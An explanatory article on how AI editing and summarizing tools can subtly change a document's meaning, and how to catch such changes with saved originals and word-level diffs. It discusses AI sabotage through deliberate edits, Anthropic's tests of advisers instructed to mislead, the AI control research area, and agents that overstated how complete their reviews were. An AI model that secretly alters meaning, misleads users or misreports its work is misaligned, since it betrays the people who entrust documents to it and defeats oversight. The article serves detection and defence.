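# Detecting small changes of meaning made by an AI that edits or summarizes documents

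## What a small meaning-altering edit is, and when it is sabotage

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a good deal of the world's copy-editing. People ask them to check the grammar of a contract or cut a forty-page report to one page. The result usually reads better than the original, but it may not mean the same thing, because changing a few words can turn a duty into a suggestion or a guess into a finding. A model can make such a change by accident, and it could also make one on purpose. In either case, a single changed word is easy to overlook in a long document.

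The *original* is the document before the AI changes it, and the *edited version* is the document the AI returns. A *meaning-altering edit* is a change that would lead a careful reader to believe or do something different. An *unrequested change* is a change that the instruction to the AI did not call for. Many unrequested changes are harmless, such as fixing a comma in a paragraph that nobody mentioned. Meaning-altering edits can also be requested, as when a writer asks the AI to soften a letter.

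Much of the trouble is that people who know the original, often because they wrote it, are tempted to treat the edited version as the same document with better punctuation. In the global survey behind Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, 66% of employees who use AI said they had, at least once, used its output at work without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

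In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political questions. They then gave each writer an AI-written paragraph to edit until it reflected the writer's opinion. The writers changed the AI's text only 23% of the time, and mostly lightly. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, pop-up warnings about the ways AI distorts writing had no reliable effect on how often they edited. Some writers who left the text unchanged may have read it closely and liked it, so the low editing rate doesn't prove careless reading. Writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better.

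### One clause, two changes

A clause from an imaginary building contract shows how little it takes.

> Original: "The contractor must notify the client within 10 days of any defect that may affect safety."
>
> Edited: "The contractor should notify the client within 10 days of any defect that affects safety."

Thirteen of the original's sixteen words come through untouched, and the edited version is, if anything, the smoother sentence.

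Changing "must" to "should" removes the contractor's obligation. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines both words for internet technical standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD means there may be valid reasons to ignore the item, provided the reader has understood and weighed the consequences. The US government's *Plain Language Guide Series* draws much the same distinction for officials, using "must" for an obligation and "should" for a recommendation. Neither text governs a private contract, and lawyers do argue over these words. Harmon's *"Should" or "Must"?* is a law-review article about distinguishing mandates from guidelines in tort claims. But the client is worse off just for having to argue, since under the original it was enough to show that ten days had passed without a notice.

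The other change, from "may affect" to "affects", is harder to notice. It means the contractor's duty to notify the client begins when a problem is confirmed rather than when it is suspected. Suppose a site manager finds a hairline crack in a load-bearing beam, and nobody yet knows whether it matters. Under the original wording, the contractor has ten days to tell the client. Under the edited wording, the contractor can commission an engineer, leave the client unwarned for the six weeks when a warning would be useful, and reasonably maintain that there was nothing to report until the findings arrived.

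Each change does damage alone. A reviewer who spots "should", restores "must" and moves on leaves behind a firm duty to report fewer defects.

### Kinds of small change

One change in the clause alters the force of a duty, and another alters its scope. Edits could change the meaning of the same imaginary contract, and the reports that go with it, in many other ways.

| Kind | Original | Edited version | Effect |
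|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation and permission | The client may inspect the site weekly. | The client must inspect the site weekly. | A right becomes a duty. |
| Negation | Workers must not enter during testing. | Workers need not enter during testing. | A ban becomes an exemption. |
| Quantity | At least two engineers must sign. | Up to two engineers must sign. | One signature is now enough. |
| Who carries the duty | The contractor must insure the site. | The site must have insurance. | Nobody in particular has to buy it. |
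| Scope | The warranty covers all pipes. | The warranty covers all water pipes. | Gas pipes drop out. |
| Time | Payment is due 30 days after delivery. | Payment is due 30 days after acceptance. | The client can delay the start of the clock. |
| "And" and "or" | The client may cancel if the work is late or unsafe. | The client may cancel if the work is late and unsafe. | Lateness alone no longer suffices. |
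| Strength of a claim | The test suggests that the weld is sound. | The test proves that the weld is sound. | An indication becomes a certainty. |
| Omission | The roof is safe to walk on, except when wet. | The roof is safe to walk on. | The exception disappears. |
| Emphasis | Although the pump passed ten tests, it failed at full load. | Although the pump failed at full load, it passed ten tests. | The facts are the same, and the reader comes away reassured. |

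These kinds of edit overlap. When "may affect" became "affects", the edit removed a word about likelihood and so narrowed the scope.

Language models have made some of these changes by mistake. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes attempts to have models translate legal text into logical rules. This is a different task from correcting a contract, but it led to the same kinds of error. One output required a complaint to be closed once the consumer had consented, when the correct rule only permitted it. That error came from an early version of the prompt and did not recur with later ones. In other cases a model joined conditions with "and" where the legal text called for "or".

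The meaning of a single "and" can affect how many years someone spends in prison. In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), a defendant who had pleaded guilty to distributing methamphetamine faced a mandatory minimum of 15 years. He hoped to avoid it through a "safety valve" in sentencing law, which lists three features of a criminal record, joined by "and", that a defendant must not have. On one reading, the law excludes only defendants who have all three features. On the other, it excludes anyone with even one. The U.S. Supreme Court chose the second reading by six votes to three, according to the Supreme Court Case Tracker. The justices are expert readers who had months to consider the unaltered text, and they still disagreed about it, so someone skimming a document is unlikely to notice when an edit changes "or" to "and".

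*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of a student essay which argued that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. A Claude Haiku model, instructed to correct only the grammar, strengthened the second claim by dropping "perhaps". It also reversed the student's reason. In the edited version, the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, but America is still not ready. The model had also received an expert's feedback on the essay, which might explain the firmer tone but seems unlikely to explain the reversal.

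Omission and slanted emphasis are harder to define, since every remaining sentence may be true. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a company's subsidiary stored fuel oil with a sulfur content close to 3%. Investors complained that the company's offering documents had not discussed a new international cap of 0.5%. The Court distinguished a pure omission, where a speaker is silent, from a half-truth, which is accurate but leaves out "critical qualifying information". The anti-fraud rule at issue covered only half-truths. Someone checking an edit can be stricter than the Court, because the original shows what should be there. If "except when wet" is missing, the checker can flag it without a theory of when silence misleads.

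Some wording changes don't alter the meaning. Replacing "notify" with "inform" leaves the contractor with the same duty. But a fixed list of safe swaps can't identify these changes, because the effect of a swap depends on the sentence. The *Plain Language Guide Series* advises officials to replace "shall" with "must", partly because "shall" can indicate either an obligation or a prediction. In most contracts this swap preserves the meaning, but it creates a new duty in a sentence where "shall" was only a prediction ("the works shall take about a year").

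### Error, drift, instruction and sabotage

Several quite different causes can put "should" where "must" stood.

Some small changes of meaning are ordinary errors. A model unintentionally misreads a clause, loses track of a condition or makes something up. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, describe the errors that build up over long editing jobs as "sparse but severe", so a reviewer who checks only a sample of pages can miss a serious one. Such errors do reach finished documents. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that the consulting firm Deloitte Australia apologised for multiple AI-generated errors in an A$440,000 report for the federal government.

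Unlike error, stylistic drift has a direction, because text that passes through a model tends to move towards that model's habits of phrasing. In experiments by Röttger and colleagues, readers who did not know which paragraphs involved AI rated the writers of AI-assisted ones 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale, and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions. The distortions were weaker, but still present, when the model had the writer's full paragraph to work from. A general push towards confidence could remove hedges like "perhaps".

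There is weak evidence that drift does not explain the change from "must" to "should". In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) counted words of obligation in human and AI writing, including news-based narratives, answers to questions and short fiction. The models used "should" and "have to" less than people did, but used "must" about as often or more. Drift towards the models' own habits would therefore not obviously turn "must" into "should". The evidence is weak because the models were composing their own text, and a model editing somebody else's contract may behave differently.

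An edit can also change meaning because of standing instructions from the operator, the company that builds a product on a model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, calls the operator the developer and ranks its instructions above the user's. It also notes that users may not know of those instructions and may have different goals from the developer. For example, an operator might instruct a tool for customer letters to prefer recommendations to commands. If a user pastes in a contract, the model follows that instruction and writes "should" throughout, which turns the contract's obligations into recommendations. Outsiders can also plant instructions. OpenAI warns that a model may mistakenly follow malicious ones hidden in web pages.

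A hidden setting in a writing tool can change its users' attitudes. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 participants wrote about social issues while an autocomplete tool offered slanted suggestions. The attitudes they reported afterwards moved towards the position the tool favoured. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, says in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that few people realize this is happening to them.

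*Sabotage* is a meaning-altering edit made on purpose, against the wishes of the person who entrusted the document. If an operator secretly sets a tool to weaken its customers' contracts, those edits are sabotage, with the model as the instrument. Edits that change meaning by accident because of an operator's clumsy house style are not. AI safety researchers worry most about sabotage where the purpose is the model's own.

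Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) tested whether a model could mislead people if it tried. Participants had to make a fictional business decision, with more material than anyone could absorb unaided, and their AI adviser was instructed to steer them wrong. People with the most aggressive adviser chose correctly less often, but also grew more suspicious of it. The subtler advisers had no statistically significant effect. Many participants noticed the attempt or discovered it when they checked the model's work. Others seem to have accepted the advice without scepticism, and Anthropic concedes that their mistakes could be due more to apathy or excessive trust than to the model's skill. The experiment was small and used 2024 models that were instructed to mislead, so it is evidence about how people respond to a misleading assistant, but hardly any evidence about whether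 a model would mislead people unprompted. AI control, the research on keeping AI systems safe to use even if they are trying to do harm, offers ways to design and test oversight without assuming that the model is trying to help its user.

The edited clause reads the same whether the AI changed "must" to "should" by mistake, out of habit, on instruction or as sabotage. Since the clause alone doesn't reveal the cause, and the client needs "must" restored in every case, it makes sense to look for changed meaning first and consider motive once there is more evidence, such as a pattern across many edits.

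### A release retyped in 1982

People were making small edits that changed a document's meaning long before language models existed. *Hand v. Dayton-Hudson*, which the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, decided in 1985, is very similar to the AI case. John Hand, a lawyer, lost his job at the Dayton-Hudson Corporation in February 1982. The company offered him $38,000 to release it from any claims he might have against it, and gave him a draft release to consider. Hand prepared his own copy on the same type and model of typewriter, with identical headings, paragraphs and punctuation, but added an exception for "claims of age discrimination and breach of contract". On 19 March he took it to a meeting with a company official named Harms, and both sides signed it. The next year Hand sued for age discrimination and breach of contract.

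Hand lost in the trial court, which found fraud and "reformed" the release, restoring the terms the company thought it was signing. The Sixth Circuit affirmed. The law normally holds people to what they sign, even if they haven't read it. The judges excused Harms because Hand had tricked Harms into not reading the release, by retyping it so carefully that Harms would never have expected a change.

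Comparing the two releases showed what had changed. The court had better evidence of Hand's purpose than the text, because he stated in an affidavit that he had prepared the release "knowingly and deliberately" and intended to "turn the tables" on the company. His purpose made a large difference to the remedy, since under Michigan law one party's mistake does not ordinarily justify rewriting a contract, but one party's mistake together with the other's fraud can. (Judge Wellford doubted that Michigan law went even that far, and concurred largely because of Hand's conduct.) None of this affects detection, because anyone who read the two documents side by side would have found the exception, whether Hand had added it deliberately or by accident.

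### What the checker has to work with

Dayton-Hudson had written the original, so a comparison was possible, but Harms had no reason to think of making one, and other checkers have less information.

A reviewer can best detect these changes with both the original and the edited version. A program can then list every word that differs, and the reviewer judges which differences matter. In the contract clause, the reviewer would look at three altered words instead of rereading a sentence that seems fine.

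A summary is harder to check than an edit. It leaves out most of its source by design, so missing words are not in themselves a sign of a problem. The checker has to determine whether the source supports each statement and, separately, whether the summary omits anything essential. Suppose a two-page summary of the building contract contains the line "contractors should report defects that affect safety". A word-by-word comparison with the eighty-page contract would produce thousands of unhelpful differences. A person or program has to find the clause that the line came from.

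A checker who has only the final text is in the worst position. They can still look for contradictions, implausible figures and claims that conflict with outside records, and sometimes that is enough. A careful reader of the sentence about self-driving cars could tell that something had gone wrong without seeing the student's draft, because the stated reason counts against the conclusion. But the edited contract clause is grammatical and sensible, so a reader could not tell from it that the original said "must". Keeping the original is the easiest precaution against this problem.

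We can measure how well a check performs in any of these positions by its *catch rate*, the share of meaning-altering edits it flags, and its *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless edits it flags. Neither rate is very useful alone, since a reviewer who flags every edit has a perfect catch rate but doesn't reduce how much anyone else has to read.

The catch rate and the false-alarm rate are easy to misread because they are shares of different groups. Say an AI makes 1,000 edits to a long contract and 20 of them alter the meaning. A check with a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% will flag 18 of those 20, along with 49 of the 980 harmless edits. Only about a quarter of the 67 flags point to a real problem, and two altered clauses go into the signed contract unflagged.

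## What AI editors change without being asked

AI editors often change wording they weren't asked to change, so finding "should" where the original had "must" is not especially surprising. How often they do this depends heavily on the task, and the best-known figures come from tasks much harder than proofreading.

### Twenty edits in a row

Those figures come from DELEGATE-52, a test that Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in April 2026. It contains 310 work environments in 52 professional domains, from accounting to crystallography and music notation. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process; 1,000 tokens is about 750 English words), five to ten editing tasks, and a set of related but irrelevant files like those found in real workplaces.

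Damage is usually hard to measure because the correct result isn't known. The researchers solved this by making every task reversible. In one task, the model splits the accounts of a non-profit called Hack Club into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one, in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original document, so any difference in content is damage. The researchers tested 19 models on runs of ten round trips, or 20 interactions, using a mix of tasks.

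The *reconstruction score* measures how much of the original is preserved. For each domain, a program splits the document into fields and compares them with the original's. In a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Suppose a recipe comes back with 800 g of butter instead of 200 g, which lowers the ingredient score to 0.75, while the steps and tips are perfect. The total is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.90, or 90 out of 100. If the model had written "0.2 kg" instead, the score would be 100. The next round trip starts from the damaged recipe, so the error usually remains and new ones are added.

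The three best models did well at first and much worse by the end.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with at least one large failure | Points lost to smaller errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% | 3.0 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% | 4.3 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% | 6.3 |

Usually, most round trips go almost perfectly and then one loses 10 to 30 points. Large failures, meaning single round trips that lose at least 10 points, account for 81% to 86% of the damage done by the three models. The final scores alone don't show this pattern, and a reader could mistake them for the result of getting a few words wrong on every pass.

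Smaller errors, such as a single altered word, lowered these models' scores by only three to six points over 20 edits (last column of the table). But the score weighs fields by a fixed formula, regardless of the consequences of an error. Changing "must" to "should" in one clause of a long contract would barely change a score like this, and it could still make the client lose a lawsuit.

With stronger models, a larger share of the loss also comes from errors in the content that remains. Missing content accounts for 70% to 73% of the loss with GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, two of the weakest models in the test, but only 22% to 27% with Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. In both cases, the rest is content that is still there but wrong. Reviewers are less likely to notice a wrong figure than a document that has shrunk.

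The split is rough, though, because Laban and colleagues calculated it by counting elements. A model that drops two ingredients and invents two others appears to have deleted nothing. When they labelled individual failures by type, the gap between models was narrower, with deletion making up 28% of failures for Claude 4.6 Opus and 43% for GPT 4o.

### How far this applies to copy-editing

Models handled code much better than prose. Of the 19 models, 17 kept Python files essentially intact over all 20 interactions. Python was the only domain where most models did so, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a score of 98 in just 11 of the 52 domains. In a separate analysis of single round trips by GPT 5.2, scores averaged 97.3 in science and engineering domains and 89.9 in everyday ones. Documents that read like ordinary prose scored somewhat lower, and repetitive documents somewhat higher. A contract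 is both prose and highly repetitive, so its score is hard to guess.

The amount of damage depends as much on the task as on the document. Splitting a ledger into files and reassembling it is much more invasive than correcting its spelling. GPT 5.2 did worse on tasks that involved splitting and merging than on those that involved local changes to strings of text. GPT 5.4's final score was about 20 points higher when it repeated one task ten times than when it rotated through several. A proofreading tool does roughly the same local job each time, so it should do less damage than the headline scores suggest.

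In a test on five domains, GPT 5.4's final score fell from 91.4 with documents of about 1,000 tokens to 59.9 with documents of about 10,000 tokens, and many contracts are longer than 10,000 tokens.

Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and all four did worse, by about six points on average. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The researchers point out that the models had to take in two to five times as much text when they used tools, and that they often wrote files out themselves instead of running code to change them. Also, no short program could complete the tasks. The result is a reason not to assume that tools make an editor careful, but it is weak evidence about a tool that can only make small replacements, which one would expect to do less harm than retyping the whole document.

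Microsoft, which employs the researchers, has since cautioned against reading too much into the study. In *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, it calls DELEGATE-52 a stress test but stands by the main finding, a loss of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at one end of the range and Claude 4.6 Sonnet at the other. The measure of corruption did not cover whether the model completed the task or would have satisfied a user. Microsoft adds that the experiment used simple tools and left out the verification steps and human oversight that commercial systems have. This is a fair point, though Microsoft sells such systems and so has an interest in making it. The note gives no figures for how much damage the extra steps prevent.

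All 19 models are also at least eight months old, and current models would probably score higher. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7 with GPT 4o to 71.5 with GPT 5.4, released 16 months later.

There is some evidence that the problem persists in newer models, though it comes from a task very different from editing a contract. In *AVCodeEdit*, a benchmark from November 2026, AI agents edit audio and video by changing a project's code. One experiment gave GPT-6.1 Sol and two other recent models 50 tasks, each with three editing goals introduced one per round. The researchers also checked material that the edits were supposed to leave alone. Of the checks that passed at the start, between 88% and 92% still passed by the third round, so the agents broke around a tenth of what they should have preserved. Goals that the models had already achieved were preserved slightly more often.

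### What happens to an argument

Comparing fields works for a ledger but less well for an essay, where an edit may change the writer's position. Abdulhai and colleagues, who found the reversed sentence about self-driving cars, studied such changes in two ways.

In the first study, 100 people in the United States wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chatbot to use however they liked. Among heavy users of the chatbot, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the group without AI. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with their essays as everyone else was with theirs.

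The study can't show that the chatbot caused people to abandon their opinions, because access to it was assigned at random but participants chose how much to use it. People with no firm view on money and happiness may have been the ones who let the chatbot write the essay. The heavy users also had the chatbot compose text for them rather than edit what they had written.

The second study is closer to editing. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student revised the essay after receiving comments from an expert, which provides a record of how people revise without AI. The researchers gave the same drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, and compared the results.

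The researchers measured changes of meaning with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They embedded each essay before and after revision, reduced each list to two numbers, and drew every revision as an arrow on a flat map. The students' arrows were short and pointed in all directions, while the models' arrows were mostly longer and tended to point the same way.

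The detailed results are less dramatic than the abstract, which says that models significantly alter meaning even when asked only for grammar edits. The grammar instruction was "Revise this essay for grammar", which doesn't forbid other changes. With this instruction and no expert comments, the three models moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 on one embedding model's scale. With the expert's comments, Gemini 2.5 Flash moved them by 0.033 and GPT-5 mini by 0.042. Those comments dealt with claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so some of the extra movement may be the model following the expert's advice.

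The study also reports large shifts under "minimal" edits, but this finding needs even more care because the instruction, according to the paper's appendix, was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which few people would call minimal. When Gemini 2.5 Flash followed this instruction without expert comments, the essays shifted by 0.347 on a second embedding model's scale, compared with 0.039 under the grammar instruction. The gap shows that the wording of a request greatly affects how much an AI editor changes, but not that models ignore requests for a light edit.

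The distances between embeddings are an imperfect measure of changes in meaning, because they have no natural unit and style can affect them too. When the models made general revisions, they cut the number of pronouns by 40% to 60% and added adjectives, which could move an essay's embedding without changing any of its claims. For a checker, missing a real change in meaning is worse. Swapping "benefits" and "drawbacks" in a sentence reverses the argument but keeps the same words and topic, so the embedding may hardly change.

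Laban and colleagues checked whether embeddings could replace their field-by-field comparison. Among documents of similar length to the original, the rank correlation between the two methods was only about 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Embeddings tended to rate seriously damaged documents as close matches because they still resembled the originals on the surface.

A shift of 0.010 or 0.042 isn't enough to tell whether a model changed the meaning. The reversed sentence about self-driving cars is better evidence than any of the distances, because anyone can read both versions and see the change. But one example isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

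*RLDE* (2026) measured needless changes more directly, in a test of grammar correction on texts by language learners. GPT-4, now several generations old, had an unnecessary-edit rate of 22.1%, compared with 12.4% for an editor restricted to a limited set of operations. GPT-4 still scored 4.5 out of 5 for preserving meaning, against 4.9 for the restricted editor, so most of its needless edits were presumably harmless. GPT-4 also scored slightly higher for overall quality, which may be why people tolerate editors that do more than they were asked.

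### A letter that changed sides

Some reversals do not look accidental. Rachel Antell, an archival producer for documentaries, describes in *I Typed 'Block the Merger.' AI Revised it to 'Drop Your Opposition.'* (2026) what happened when she used an AI tool on a campaign website. The campaign concerned a lawsuit by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 11 other attorneys general to block the film studio Paramount from taking over Warner Bros. Discovery. A group called Neighbors for Strong Communities had been texting Californians that jobs would leave the state unless Bonta settled.

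The group's website offered to help people write to Bonta and suggested they describe a time when they struggled for work. On 20 August 2026, Antell typed: "Thank you AG Bonta for working to BLOCK THE MERGER and save media jobs." Moments later a draft arrived in her email account, signed with her name and ZIP code. It described a memory she had not supplied, of being unable to find steady work, and urged Bonta to "drop your opposition" to the merger.

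The reversal is well documented, because Antell published screenshots of her message and of the draft. The letters go through Influent, an AI company whose founder, Tanner Kelly, also co-founded the campaign group. Kelly calls the letters "AI-assisted" and says the software helps people tell their real stories. The site let people review a letter before sending it, which is how Antell caught the reversal.

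We can only infer the cause. Antell argues that the conclusion was "seemingly set before you type a word" and that the tool was serving a client, although Kelly has declined to say who pays for the campaign. Antell is probably right about the fixed conclusion, because the group wanted a settlement and a letter-writing tool built for its campaign would naturally include that demand. But she didn't see the model's instructions, and she reports only one message and one reply. A model that misread her message could have produced the same letter.

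Someone could settle the question by sending the site a dozen messages supporting the merger and a dozen opposing it. If all 24 letters came back asking Bonta to drop the case, a misreading would be a very poor explanation. Even this wouldn't prove that anyone intended to misrepresent opponents' views. The designers may have assumed that only supporters would fill in the form, and never considered what the tool would do with a message like Antell's.

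### What one change reveals about intent

AI editors often change a document's meaning by accident, so finding an unrequested change in meaning is weak evidence of sabotage. For illustration, suppose that one AI editor in a thousand is a saboteur, that a saboteur always makes at least one such change, and that an honest editor makes at least one by accident in 40% of long documents. Finding such a change in a long document then multiplies the odds of sabotage by 100/40, or 2.5. The probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 400, which is too low to justify an accusation.

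If honest editors made this kind of mistake in only 1% of documents, the same discovery would multiply the odds of sabotage by 100, raising its probability to about 1 in 11. It would then be reckless not to investigate.

None of these studies measured how often a current model changes the meaning of a clause when asked to proofread a contract, which is the rate needed for the calculation. DELEGATE-52 involved heavier editing, and the distances between essays don't show how many claims were altered. An organisation that wants the rate will have to measure it with its own tool on its own documents.

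Several changes that all favour the same party would be more suspicious than one, although the models that revised the students' essays also drifted in a common direction without being asked. A single change would be stronger evidence if the editor made fewer unrequested changes overall. If a tool is allowed to fix only spelling and punctuation but changes "must" to "should", someone should find out why.

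## Limiting the edits and recording every one

Someone checking whether an AI editor overstepped its permission needs to know what it was allowed to change and what it changed. Ordinary document tools are enough for this if used in the right order.

1. Before the AI sees the document, save a copy of the original where the AI can't write to it. Record the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents that will almost certainly come out different if anyone alters the file.
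2. Write down which changes the AI may make.
3. Take the AI's edits as a separate file or list, never as changes to the saved original.
4. Compute a *diff*, the list of words deleted from and inserted into the original to give the edited version. Use a program that the AI doesn't control.
5. Accept the changes that the permission covers. Reject the others, or send them to someone who knows the document.
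6. Run the diff again between the original and the final version, to make sure it contains only the accepted changes.

People skip the first step because they assume they can always get the original back. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could find of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks, in which they commit to checking whether their models are dangerous. In nine cases, a developer had changed a file's text but kept the same web address or version label. Only a reader who had kept the earlier file could have noticed. Anthropic had also withdrawn three earlier versions of a compliance document. The document's changelog describes those versions, so outsiders can read what Anthropic says it changed but can't check it.

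### How a diff finds the changes

A diff program looks for the *longest common subsequence*, the longest series of words that both versions contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the contract clause, that series has 13 words:

> The contractor … notify the client within 10 days of any defect that … safety

Any other word in the original is a deletion, and any other word in the edited version is an insertion. Of the original's 16 words, three are deletions ("must", "may" and "affect"). Of the edited version's 15, two are insertions ("should" and "affects"). In general, if the versions have N and M words and share L, the shortest diff has N + M − 2L changes. Here that is 16 + 15 − 2 × 13 = 5.

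The 13 words are easy to find by eye in one sentence, but not in eighty pages. The standard method, from *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations* (Myers, 1986), treats the problem as finding a route across a grid. The original's words run along the top and the edited version's words run down the side. The route starts in the top left corner and ends in the bottom right. A step to the right deletes a word of the original, and a step down inserts a word of the edited version. A diagonal step keeps a word, and is possible only where the two versions match. The route with the fewest steps right and down gives the shortest diff.

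| Steps | Words | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 diagonal | The contractor | 0 |
| 1 right | delete "must" | 1 |
| 1 down | insert "should" | 1 |
| 10 diagonal | notify the client within 10 days of any defect that | 0 |
| 2 right | delete "may" and "affect" | 2 |
| 1 down | insert "affects" | 1 |
| 1 diagonal | safety | 0 |

The algorithm first finds how far it can get without any insertions or deletions, which is just past "The contractor". It then finds the furthest points it can reach with one insertion or deletion, then two, and so on, stopping when it reaches the far corner. The running time grows with the length of the text multiplied by the number of differences, so lightly edited documents are quick to compare even when long. On a 1980s minicomputer, a version of the program compared two sequences of 1.5 million bytes, with more than 500 differences, in under two minutes.

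Two versions of a document can have more than one shortest diff. For example, if an AI deletes one of two identical consecutive sentences, a program may mark either one as deleted. But any correct diff reproduces the edited version exactly when applied to the original, so it includes every change to the compared text. A reviewer reading the two versions side by side could miss a change.

A reviewer needs to make only two decisions about the five changes in the clause, one for the block where "must" became "should" and one for the block where "may affect" became "affects". Martin and Van Durme (2026), in *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring*, use the number of such blocks as one measure of how much work a revision gives its reviewer. Grouping also makes the changes easier to read. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on revision, contrasts ordinary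 diffs, which highlight surface changes, with methods that match corresponding phrases and can label a change as a substitution.

### Lines, words or characters

The same algorithm can compare lines, words or single characters. *Diff and Longest Common Subsequence (LCS) with Hunt/Szymanski and Kuo/Cross algorithms* (2022) explains that the original Unix diff program, which Doug McIlroy and J. W. Hunt wrote in the mid-1970s, compares lines. Comparing lines suits computer code, where lines are short. In many text files a whole paragraph is one line, so a line diff of the contract would show the entire clause deleted and another inserted, and the reviewer would have to find the changed words.

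A character diff has the opposite problem. "Must" and "should" share a "u" and an "s", but in opposite orders, so the diff keeps only one of them and marks eight one-letter changes around it. The other change is easier to read, because the diff just deletes "may" and adds an "s" to "affect". But a change from 10 days to 100 would appear as one extra zero, which is easy to overlook. A word diff shows the old number struck out and the new one beside it. Word diffs are usually the best choice for prose, though it's better to count punctuation marks separately so that a new comma doesn't make the word before it look changed.

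Microsoft Word's Compare command can work at either level. According to Microsoft's *Compare document differences using the legal blackline option*, the command puts the result in a third document by default and leaves the two originals unchanged.

### What a text comparison can miss

A diff covers only the text that someone gives it. Even there, it can present a change in a misleading way.

A common subsequence has to stay in order, so a moved clause appears as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another. Word can label these "moved from" and "moved to", according to Clio, which sells software to law firms. The reviewer should still compare the moved text with its old wording, in case the AI altered it, and read it in its new place. Moving "except when wet" from a sentence about the roof to a sentence about the stairs changes the meaning of both.

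Word files also contain information that plain text leaves out. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 642 editing tasks in Word and checked both the requested change and things the agent should have left alone, such as surrounding text and table dimensions. In one example, an agent types bullet characters instead of creating a list, so the page looks right but Word doesn't treat it as a list. A similar fault could do harm in a contract. If an AI replaces an automatic cross-reference with the typed words "clause 14.2", the text looks the same at first, but the reference becomes wrong when someone inserts a clause above the one it refers to.

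The best of the eight agent systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 87.1% of the tasks, and the other seven passed between 44.5% and 66.7%. Three people who did the same tasks averaged 82.8%. An agent could fail a task by not making the requested change, so these figures don't measure how often agents caused hidden damage. They do suggest that a comparison of important documents should include numbering, cross-references, footnotes, comments and hidden text. It should also include formatting, because a comparison of the words alone would miss that a clause had been struck through.

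Tables need to be compared cell by cell, with each figure tied to its row and column headings. If an AI swaps the headings "Price" and "Deposit", every row is wrong even though no figure has changed. For PDFs, software has to extract the text first. *Metag* (2026) describes a pipeline that does this, runs a diff on the extracted blocks of text, and records the page and position of every change. If the extraction loses a minus sign, though, the diff can't show what happened to it.

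Invisible characters mostly cause false alarms. A non-breaking space looks like an ordinary one but has a different code, so a comparison may treat two identical-looking phrases as different. The usual remedy is to convert both texts to a standard form before comparing them. A list of what the conversion changed is worth keeping, because an invisible character in the middle of a word or a number needs an explanation.

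### Why the AI's own account is not enough

Asking the AI what it changed would be easier than recording every edit, and its answer is useful as a statement of what it meant to do. But the answer can miss accidental changes, and an AI trying to sabotage the document would have every reason to leave out the important ones.

AI agents also tend to exaggerate how thoroughly they have worked. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had agents review large collections of documents. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable left 128 of their reviews incomplete, and in 87 of those they explicitly overstated what they had done. The rate could be quite different for agents listing their edits, since these agents were only reviewing documents.

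People also leave a lot out when they describe their own revisions. Zhu compared the AI developers' announcements and changelogs with what had changed in their frameworks. Across eight revisions with a published account, a reader could not have identified 64% of the material changes from the account. The figure was 30% when accounts got credit for mentioning the general kind of change. Readers could not have identified 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For example, Google DeepMind removed both the "2x" and the baseline years of 2020–2024 from its threshold for AI that speeds up research, while its announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels.

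The exact percentages depend on judgement, since language models did much of the coding and no other person coded the changes independently. Zhu suggests, without inferring an intent to conceal, that people who write a changelog record the revision they think they are making. An AI's list of changes could go wrong in the same way. In the one revision where Zhu compared a redline (a marked-up diff) with the developer's prose accounts, the redline showed all five material changes, but the prose didn't identify two of them.

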